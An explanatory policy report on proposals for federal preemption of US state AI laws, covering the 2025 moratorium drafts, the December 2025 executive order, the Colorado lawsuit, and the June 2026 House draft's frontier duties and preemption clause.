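# Frontier-only or broad preemption of state AI laws, and what a deal would cost AI safety advocates among their allies

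## What is federal preemption, and what would it mean to limit it to frontier developers?

Federal preemption occurs when US federal law displaces state law. Since 2025, the White House and some members of Congress have tried to use it against state laws on artificial intelligence. Congress has so far not enacted a general override, and states have kept legislating. By July 2026 they had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

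Some advocates who worry mainly about catastrophe from very advanced AI have considered accepting the loss of some state laws in return for a federal law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models. How good that trade is depends on which state laws would be lost. Frontier-only preemption would displace only state rules on catastrophic risk from those companies' models. Broad preemption would also displace state laws on matters such as child safety, consumer protection and discrimination.

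### Where the power comes from

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", even where state law says otherwise. Preemption is express when a federal statute explicitly displaces state law, and implied when courts infer this from the statute's structure and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that courts infer preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves states no room, as with nuclear safety, or when a state law conflicts with a federal one. Laws conflict if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

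An express preemption clause does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced certain state injury claims, although the statute's preemption clause did not cover them. A clause limited to frontier safety would therefore not guarantee that state laws outside its scope survive. Drafters deal with this by adding savings clauses, usually called carve-outs in the AI debate, which exempt named kinds of state law. Judges have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied that presumption inconsistently, and in 2016 the Court suggested that it does not apply when a statute has an express clause. Courts therefore may not protect state laws from a loosely worded clause.

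A federal rule can also be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since states can require employers to pay more. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives nutrition labels as an example of a ceiling. Food companies wanted one national label, and Congress gave them one by writing strict rules that states could enforce but not change. But after Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress barred such state laws and replaced them with a far weaker federal standard. Most of the argument over AI preemption is about ceilings, because a floor would leave stricter state laws in place.

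In both of those cases Congress supplied a federal rule along with the override, and Fu and Phillips-Robins find that it usually does. They also give a constitutional reason for doing so. The Supreme Court has held that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless a federal scheme regulates the private actors involved. A moratorium departs from that practice because it is a federal ban on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set time, with little or no federal rule in their place.

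A president cannot preempt state law alone, because an executive order only instructs the executive branch. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but generally only where Congress has given it authority over the subject. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, doubted that the Federal Communications Commission has such authority over AI models. An order can still put pressure on states. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to sue states and authorized agencies to withhold federal funds, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Bullock, writing about a leaked draft, thought the funding threat was the part most likely to change what states do, particularly in smaller conservative states that need the money.

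### The state laws at stake

**Frontier safety.** Three states have laws on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, two of them modeled on California's SB 53, signed in September 2025. The definitions in SB 53's enacted text, available on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page, determine who must comply. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, and a large frontier developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological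 or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

California requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for assessing and reducing these risks, but it sets no safety standard itself. These developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and none may retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the approach as a way of producing evidence for later policy, with companies designing the safeguards and public bodies gaining the means to check the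 companies' claims.

New York's RAISE Act began as a more demanding bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party to check whether a company has followed its own framework. New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it in negotiations under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

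| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
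| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Notable feature | Protection for whistleblowers | New oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Protection for whistleblowers |

The dates for Illinois come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties for New York and Illinois from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

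The three laws are similar, which weakens a common argument for preemption, that companies face a patchwork of contradictory rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), already calls them a de facto national framework. Stricter designs have mostly failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* cites California's SB 1047, vetoed by Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, judges mandatory transparency the right place to start. Congress could therefore copy most of the three laws into a federal act, though the Illinois audit requirement is the part most easily lost.

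**Child safety and chatbots.** California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is a machine where someone might think otherwise, maintain a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and remind users they know to be minors to take breaks. The R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* criticizes the law as a danger to free speech and data security. States have also barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Fu and Phillips-Robins count twenty-two states that did so in 2024 alone.

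**Consumer protection and training-data disclosure.** A separate California law requires the developer of any generative AI system available to Californians to publish documentation about its training data. The requirement has applied since January 1, 2026 and covers systems released from 2022 onward. It has no computing-power or revenue threshold, so OpenAI and a ten-person start-up both have to comply. Seventeen states passed laws in 2024 that restrict or require disclosure of AI in political advertising.

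**Algorithmic discrimination.** Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known attempt to prevent it. The act covered systems that help make "consequential" decisions about people in areas such as housing, employment, health care and education. It required developers to document their systems, assess them for bias and take reasonable care to protect consumers from discrimination, even before anyone had shown that a particular decision was unlawful. The state postponed the act to June 30, 2026. Writing about the Illinois law, the law firm Akerman referred to what Colorado's act "had attempted", and in October 2026 Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* was still describing a court fight over Colorado. The act is therefore a better guide to what a discrimination law can contain than to what companies must do today. Texas narrowed a similar bill to little more than confirming that existing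 discrimination law applies to AI and banning deliberate violations of constitutional rights. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy 2026) reports a general retreat from holding developers responsible for bias, with state lawmakers turning to narrower bills on chatbots and on AI at work.

### The five choices in a preemption clause

Five choices settle how much of this a federal clause displaces: which companies it covers, which of their activities, which subjects of state law, for how long, and what federal rule takes the place of the state one. An invented clause shows how they work together. Suppose that Title I of a federal act copies the duties in SB 53, and that the act continues:

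> For five years, no State may enforce against a large frontier developer any law on catastrophic risk from the development or deployment of its models. The duties in Title I apply instead.

This is frontier-only preemption. It displaces SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, at least for the large companies, and leaves the other groups of state law in place. If the words "catastrophic risk from" were removed, the clause would still name only large frontier developers, last five years and refer to Title I, but it would bar any state law on the development or deployment of those companies' models. California could no longer make OpenAI or Google disclose training data, or enforce its chatbot rules against them. A discrimination law like Colorado's could not bind them as developers. Title I copies SB 53, so it covers none of these subjects.

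The result would also be lopsided, because a small company with a companion app would still have to follow California's rules on suicidal users, while the makers of the most widely used chatbots would not. A clause that covers only a handful of companies can still be broad, because their products reach so many people.

As long as the subject stays narrow, widening the list of companies matters much less. Replacing "a large frontier developer" with "any person" in the original clause would displace little more state law, since the state laws on catastrophic risk apply only to frontier developers anyway. The subject is therefore the first thing to check when judging a bill quickly.

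Activities are harder to define. A clause might cover the development of a model and leave its deployment to the states, as the House draft of June 2026 was meant to do. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws don't fit clearly into either category. A rule on how a company offers a chatbot to the public looks like a rule on deployment, but if the company can comply only by retraining the model, a court might call it a rule on development. Frontier laws can be ambiguous in the same way. SB 53 requires a risk summary when a company releases a model, and a state could argue that this duty concerns deployment and so is not preempted.

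If a preemption clause has a time limit, the states get their power back when it expires, without having to win another vote in Congress. A three-year clause is therefore a much smaller concession than a permanent one, though three years is a long time in a field that changes this fast.

Adding the words "to the extent that Title I imposes an equivalent duty" to the invented clause would make it one-to-one preemption, which displaces a state rule only if the same federal act contains an equivalent. Illinois could then keep its audit requirement, because Title I copies SB 53, which doesn't require an audit. Without Title I, the original clause would be a moratorium on state regulation of frontier developers, with the constitutional problem that Fu and Phillips-Robins describe.

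SB 53 contains a frontier-only preemption clause that applies to local governments. It overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. It does not override a city's rule on AI in hiring, even if the software runs on a frontier model. A state can also make room for federal rules before Congress forces it to. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then choose to comply with the federal rule instead, but the state must withdraw the option if that rule no longer qualifies.

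No version of the clause settles whether it would preempt generally applicable laws, such as fraud and negligence law, which cover AI along with everything else. A company could argue that a negligence claim over a model's design is a "law on the development of its models". Only an exception in the text would give much protection against that reading.

### The two camps

The people weighing such clauses fall roughly into two camps. Safety advocates are groups and researchers mainly concerned with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both sponsored SB 53. Harms-focused groups are mainly concerned with harm from AI already in use. They include child-safety organizations such as Common Sense Media, consumer, privacy and civil-rights groups, and labor unions.

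The line between them is blurred, and they worked together on SB 53. A California Legislature analysis lists a third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy group. The act also provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, with three seats for labor organizations and three for stakeholders such as consumer advocates and ethicists. The consortium has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it gave other groups a provision of their own in a frontier bill.

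Safety advocates and harms-focused groups both opposed the moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. The Center for American Progress (2025) concluded that it would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. For harms-focused groups, those included existing laws and ones they were working toward. Safety advocates had no frontier law yet, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills, but the moratorium would have made both unenforceable if they passed, with no federal rule in exchange.

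If a federal override of state AI laws came with federal frontier rules, safety advocates would get something for the state laws they gave up, but allies such as a parents' group that had worked for two years on a chatbot law could lose that law and get nothing in return.

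## What did the 2025 moratorium and the December 2025 executive order reach?

Every version of the moratorium that Congress drafted in 2025 covered all four groups of state law, and none imposed federal rules on AI developers in return. Trump's December 2025 executive order could not override state law by itself, but it directed federal agencies to act against much the same range of laws. Most of the bargaining was over exemptions. Child-safety laws got the most generous ones, at least on paper, and frontier-safety laws got none.

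### The House moratorium

The House of Representatives passed the first version of the moratorium on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The moratorium took up a few pages of a very long budget bill, *HR 1*. Section 43201(c) would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

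That sentence covered existing and new laws, and it applied to companies of every size. Because it included "automated decision systems," it also reached well beyond what most people would call advanced AI. The bill defined these systems to include processes that use ordinary statistics or data analytics to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, that materially influences or replaces a human decision. Software that scores prospective tenants or ranks job applicants fits this definition.

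Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, later listed state laws that a version with the same core sentence would block. Her list, published in a committee press release, includes California's training-data law, Colorado's AI Act, bans on rent-setting software in Colorado and three cities, and the provisions in seventeen states' privacy laws, including those of Texas and Tennessee, that let people opt out of automated profiling. Some entries are a stretch. Cantwell included old robocall laws, one from Arkansas in 1981, on the theory that an automatic dialer counts as AI, and a court might well have disagreed. The discrimination, rent and profiling laws are much clearer cases because they regulate automated decisions directly.

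The exemptions were narrow. One condition was that a law's "primary purpose and effect" be to clear the way for AI, for example by speeding up permits. Another was that a generally applicable law treat AI the same way as comparable software without AI. The drafters joined these conditions with "and", so read literally, an ordinary consumer law survived only if its main purpose was also to clear the way for AI. Courts might have avoided this odd result by holding that a general law does not "regulate" AI, but companies could still have argued for the literal reading.

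According to IAPP, the House added a late exemption to the moratorium for laws that carry criminal penalties. A state could therefore still have prosecuted someone under a statute that made it a crime to use AI to make child sexual abuse material. But it could not have enforced a civil rule that required a chatbot company to refer suicidal users to a hotline. The moratorium would also have blocked Montana's law on election deepfakes, which lets candidates sue and a regulator impose civil penalties.

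The House bill offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The same section gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems with commercial AI, but it placed no duty on any developer. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, warned of a "regulatory vacuum". The lack of federal rules also exposed the measure to Fu and Phillips-Robins' constitutional objection to banning state laws without a federal scheme.

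### The broadband version

The Senate took up the bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bill pass without the usual 60 votes but allows only provisions that affect the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal money. His June 5 text, which TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints, used the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, through which the federal government pays states to extend high-speed internet.

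Cruz added $500 million to the program and barred it from paying states that did not comply with the moratorium. The ten-year term and the description of the forbidden laws stayed the same. The Senate text dropped the exemption for criminal penalties, which put at risk even the criminal deepfake laws that the House text had exempted. Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on what reconciliation allows, had approved a version that called the ban a "temporary pause".

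The main dispute became how much a state would lose by refusing the pause. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a fact sheet from the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican majority, called the pause voluntary because only states that chose to take some of the new $500 million would have to observe it. It also argued that no single state should set AI rules for the whole country, and that a patchwork of state laws could cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

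Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, found that the draft put more than new money at risk. One subsection applied only to new money, but another let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from any state that broke the pause, without distinguishing new grants from the $42.45 billion that the program had already committed. A state that accepted a few million dollars of new money and later enforced an AI law covered by the pause could lose its entire broadband grant. Even a state that took no new money could become subject to the pause, because if the department withdrew its existing grant for poor performance, any replacement money would come with the same condition.

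Cantwell read the draft more broadly still. An analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee's website argued that every state would have to certify compliance, even one that took none of the new money. Its example was Utah, which had $317 million in broadband funds and laws requiring businesses to disclose their use of AI. The Center for American Progress noted that the drafters had reportedly rewritten the text by June 27 to limit the pause's effect on older money. That effect mattered because a state can easily turn down a small optional grant, but a threat to money it has already planned to spend works much like a ban.

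Bullock and Arnold also concluded that companies could probably enforce the pause themselves. In 1992 the Supreme Court let an airline sue to stop a state from enforcing rules that a similarly worded federal statute preempted. An AI company could have brought the same kind of suit, even if the Commerce Department did nothing.

The later drafts offered no better federal substitute for state laws than the House version had. They set aside $25 million of the new money to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure, but imposed no safety, disclosure or consumer rules on the companies selling it.

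### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had planned an amendment to remove the measure. She wanted to keep Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects recording artists against AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz instead agreed on new wording that cut the pause from ten years to five and, according to Axios (2025), exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses.

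The compromise text, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, also settled part of the argument over money by requiring only states that took some of the new $500 million to observe the pause. A state that took the money and then broke the pause could still lose its older grants. Cantwell objected that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make states take the new money by refusing to approve their broadband plans without it.

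The compromise exempted "a generally applicable law or regulation" and gave examples, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But it exempted these laws only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium*, a second commentary with the same main title, that the exemption probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a company could call that disproportionate almost by definition. Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the burden test applied only to the last item on the list, judge-made common law, as defenders of the text could argue, partly because a comma separated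 the test from the list. They also saw little reason to worry that common law, which is general by nature, would single out AI.

California's SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, was then still a bill, but it shows how the exemption would have worked. A chatbot company would argue that a law about chatbots is not generally applicable. California would answer that the exemption listed child online safety as an example of a general law. The company would then argue that the duties were disproportionate, since an ordinary website or a human counselor did not have to meet them. If a judge accepted either argument, the state could not enforce the law. Even if the state eventually won, it might spend much of the five-year pause in court.

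The laws most likely to pass these tests were those that least needed an exemption, such as an old fraud statute that applies to AI only incidentally. States write AI-specific laws because they think AI causes a problem that general laws miss, but targeting AI counted against a law under the burden test. The burden test also weakened the existing protection for general laws. Arnold and Bullock gave facial-recognition and data-protection laws as examples that the earlier text might have spared and the new text might not.

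The House's exemption for criminal penalties was cruder but more predictable, because anyone could read a state law and see whether it carried a criminal penalty, while nobody could know whether a burden was undue until a court had ruled. The "child-safety" compromise had no exemption for criminal penalties, so in that respect a state ban on AI-made child sexual abuse material was less secure under it than under the original House bill.

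Opponents on the left and right objected at once. In a letter posted on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, a coalition warned that states would have to prove that their laws did not unduly burden AI systems. The text did not assign the burden of proof to anyone, but it gave companies an argument they could use in every case. In a collection of reactions that the committee also published, the consumer group Public Citizen called the new version a "Trojan horse", and the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis said that lobbyists had left a "semi-truck sized" loophole in it.

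The deal lasted about a day. Blackburn had abandoned it by Monday night, and Axios (2025) reported that the burden test had drawn much of the opposition. Blackburn told MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, that the wording was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online privacy. She therefore left room for preemption that came with a federal rule.

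The compromise offered safety advocates nothing and was almost the reverse of frontier-only preemption. It was meant to win over people who cared about children and musicians, but any state that took the money would have been unable to enforce a future law on catastrophic risk for five years.

### The 99–1 vote and the defense bill

Early on July 1, Cruz withdrew the five-year compromise, which the legislative tracker Bill Sponsor records as *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025). Blackburn returned to the original plan, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Their amendment's entire instruction was "Strike section 40012", according to the U.S. Senate's text. The Senate agreed to it by 99 votes to 1, as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025) records. Because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, the senators were voting on whether to strike the ten-year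 version.

The margin is a poor measure of how many senators oppose preemption. Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to remove the measure once it was clear that it would fail. PBS reported that the only vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's wider budget bill. Cruz blamed China, Governor Newsom and left-wing groups, among others, for the defeat, but PBS pointed out that many Republican state legislators, attorneys general and governors had also objected. The vote does show that almost no senator would defend this version, which had a long term and set no federal rules, once a prominent Republican had turned against it.

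Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the defense authorization bill, which attracts unrelated measures because Congress passes it every year. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Members of both parties, attorneys general and governors objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. They never brought a text to a vote, so there is no clause to compare with the earlier ones, and the final defense act did not preempt state AI laws.

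### What the December 2025 order does now

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. Sections 3 to 7 direct federal agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. Section 8 concerns a law that the White House would ask Congress to pass. The exemptions for child safety and other subjects appear only in section 8, so they do not limit what the agencies may do in the meantime.

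Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. That policy, to sustain American "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national framework, is so general that almost any regulation arguably conflicts with it. The task force still needs a legal ground to win in court. Possible grounds in the order are that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

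Section 4 directed the Commerce Department to publish, within 90 days, a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure criterion is the one that matters for frontier safety, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's training-data law all work mainly through disclosure. It is up to the courts to decide whether any of these laws violates the First Amendment, but the order gives the department a reason to review them.

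Section 5 of the order makes states with laws on the Commerce Department's list ineligible, as far as federal law allows, for BEAD broadband money that does not go toward building networks. This revives the link between broadband funds and AI laws that the Senate had removed five months earlier. Other agencies must consider whether they can attach a similar condition to their own discretionary grants. A state that already has a conflicting law could keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant runs, which would in effect create a moratorium by contract, one state at a time.

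The order also assigns tasks to two independent agencies. The Federal Communications Commission must consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the closest the order comes to a federal substitute for the state frontier laws, but it does not specify what companies would have to disclose, and Bullock's doubts about the commission's authority over AI models apply here. The deadline also runs from the publication of the Commerce Department's list, so a late list delays the standard as well. The Federal Trade Commission must issue a policy statement on when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. That statement gives the agency's view of the law but does not bind the courts.

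### The Colorado case

Colorado's AI Act is the only state law the order mentions. The order says the act's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. On this reasoning, a lender whose model accurately predicts that one group repays loans less often might have to distort the prediction to equalize approvals. Supporters of such laws would answer that a model can match past data and still be unfair, because the data may reflect earlier discrimination. They would add that the Colorado act required reasonable care rather than equal results.

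The first lawsuit came from Elon Musk's company xAI. On April 9, 2026, it asked a federal court in Colorado to block the act before it took effect on June 30, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. The law firm Proskauer said this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

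The department relied on the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution, which restricts discrimination by government. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) describe its two claims in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department argues that Colorado's law compels developers to discriminate by making them guard against unintended differences between groups. It also argues that the law permits discrimination by exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

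A win on that ground would threaten other state laws on algorithmic discrimination. It would do little against SB 53 or a chatbot law, because neither requires companies to consider race or sex. The department would need a different argument against those laws, such as one based on interstate commerce or the First Amendment. The Colorado case is therefore weak evidence that the order can lead courts to strike down frontier or child-safety laws.

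Work on the rest of the executive order moved slowly. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's list was due by March 11. The Justice Department did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether its lawsuit was connected to the Commerce Department's review. The Commerce Department had still not published the list when Jenner & Block (2026) summarized the case for its May newsletter.

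Colorado was already retreating from the act when the Justice Department joined the case. The Miami Herald (2026) reported at the time that state lawmakers expected to introduce a reform bill within days. The AI Law Wiki (2026), a less dependable source than court or state records, describes a bill, SB 26-189, that drops the required bias audits and disclosures and delays the act to January 2027. It also reports that the federal court paused enforcement. Colorado had already postponed the act once by the time xAI sued, so the order cannot be the only cause of the retreat. But a state that is already unsure of its law has less reason to defend it when the federal government joins the challenge.

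### What the order asks of Congress

Section 8 required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The recommendation could not propose to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on computing and data-center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on how state governments buy and use AI. Laws on frontier safety, consumer protection and discrimination were not among the listed exemptions, though the advisers could add others.

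The child-safety exemption is firmer than the one in the Blackburn–Cruz compromise because it has no burden test. It covers only state laws that are "otherwise lawful", and a company might argue that a chatbot law violates free speech, but a court would have to decide that anyway if someone challenged the law. The greater weakness is that section 8 limits only what the White House advisers may recommend, so Congress can write a narrower exemption or none.

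In March 2026 the White House published a National AI Legislative Framework, a recommendation to Congress with no legal force of its own. Barnes & Thornburg cite the framework and the executive order as part of the administration's broader stance on state AI regulation. In June the White House made an offer on children's online safety.

The table compares the written offers across the four groups of state law from the previous section. In the two Senate versions, the effect on a state also depended on the broadband money.

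| Offer | Frontier safety | Child safety and chatbots | Consumer protection and training data | Algorithmic discrimination | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for 10 years | Civil rules blocked; criminal provisions exempt | AI-specific civil rules blocked; status of general laws doubtful | AI-specific civil rules blocked | None |
| Senate broadband version, June 5, 2025 | Blocked for 10 years | AI-specific rules blocked, including criminal ones | AI-specific rules blocked; status of general laws doubtful | AI-specific rules blocked | None |
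| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, June 29, 2025 | Blocked for 5 years | Exempt only if generally applicable and not unduly burdensome | AI-specific rules blocked; general laws subject to the burden test | AI-specific rules blocked | None |
| December 2025 order: agency action | Open to lawsuits and funding conditions; disclosure duties a likely target | Open to lawsuits and funding conditions | Open to lawsuits and funding conditions; disclosure duties a likely target | Justice Department joined the case against Colorado | Possible disclosure standard, contents unspecified |
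| December 2025 order: proposed legislation | No exemption | Exempt if otherwise lawful | No exemption | No exemption | A "minimally burdensome" national standard, contents unspecified |

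## Did the June 2026 House draft reach beyond frontier developers?

The June 2026 House draft, the Great American AI Act, did reach beyond frontier developers, though lawyers disagree about how far. It would have placed safety duties on a few frontier developers while barring states from regulating the development of any AI model by any company. Even the office of one of its two sponsors named laws outside frontier safety that the draft would displace.

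Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Sponsors circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan attributed her support to the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April. Four other House members, two from each party, joined the release. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours.

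### The federal duties

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) includes substantial federal rules, most of them taken from the state frontier laws it would displace. The draft uses the same computing threshold for a frontier model and the same revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. It also exempts any developer with $50 million or less in annual revenue, which the state laws do not.

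Large frontier developers would have a year to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they would have to follow it. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. That deadline matches California's but is longer than New York's and Illinois's. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the federal definition of an incident does not require actual harm, so the failure of a safeguard would count. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation.

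The draft's audit requirements go further than anything in state law. Twice a year, a large frontier developer would have to hire an outside auditor licensed by CAISI. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, the federal auditor would also judge whether the company's framework and safeguards were good enough. Under the draft, they would be good enough if they reduced risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the audit rules "aggressive", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

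The auditors' power would be limited. The draft sets penalties for a developer that fails to hire an auditor, withholds records or misleads CAISI about the results, but Bullock could not find a clear penalty for a developer whose safeguards the auditor judges inadequate. The draft also gives auditors immunity from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had audited. Because that immunity covers state-law claims, it is also a small preemption, separate from the main clause.

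CAISI would get a legal basis, a director and an authorization of $100 million a year for three years, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts its current funding at $15 million. The Commerce Department could also set minimum quality standards for the documents companies publish. Bullock considers this rulemaking power a major advantage over the state laws. His example is xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more.

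States would lose the power to write their own rules, but their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules and could opt in to receive the companies' confidential reports.

On frontier safety, then, the draft would have replaced the state laws with stronger requirements, at least on paper. But the preemption clause has no delayed start, so California would have lost the power to enforce SB 53 on the day the act became law, while companies would have had up to a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire their first auditors. The duties and the preemption would both have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, so states would have given up three years of lawmaking for as little as two years of federal frameworks and audits.

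### The preemption clause

Section 121 would have barred states and local governments from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban on establishing laws would have stopped states from passing new laws on model development for three years, including frontier laws stricter than the three they already have.

The definitions determine how much this covers. A model is a set of weights, which are numerical values that machine learning calculates from training data. Development is what a developer does to a model before deploying it, such as deciding what to train it for, training it, and judging whether it is safe enough to release. Deploying a model means making it available to use, copy or combine with other software. A developer is anyone who directs the training of a model, including anyone who fine-tunes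 an existing model by training it further for a particular purpose.

The clause has three exemptions. First, it does not preempt generally applicable laws or change the remedies available under common law, such as a negligence claim. Second, it does not preempt laws on activities that occur "upon or after" deployment, including the distribution, offering or use of any product built on a model. Third, it leaves states the powers that the act gives them. The exemption for general laws has no burden test of the kind that caused the Blackburn–Cruz compromise to fail, so a company could not defeat a fraud statute merely by showing that it heavily burdened AI.

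The clause was much narrower than the moratorium. It covered only models, not AI systems or automated decisions in general, and only one stage of a model's life cycle. It lasted three years instead of ten. Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that it appeared to leave states free to keep passing laws on the use of AI.

But it has no computing threshold, no revenue threshold and no limit on subject. A ten-person company that fine-tunes a freely available model to score prospective tenants would owe nothing under the federal transparency and audit rules, because it has trained nothing near the frontier. It would still be a developer under section 121, and a state could not enforce a law that specifically regulated how it trained its model to avoid bias. OpenAI would get the same protection, and its federal duties concern catastrophic risk, not discrimination.

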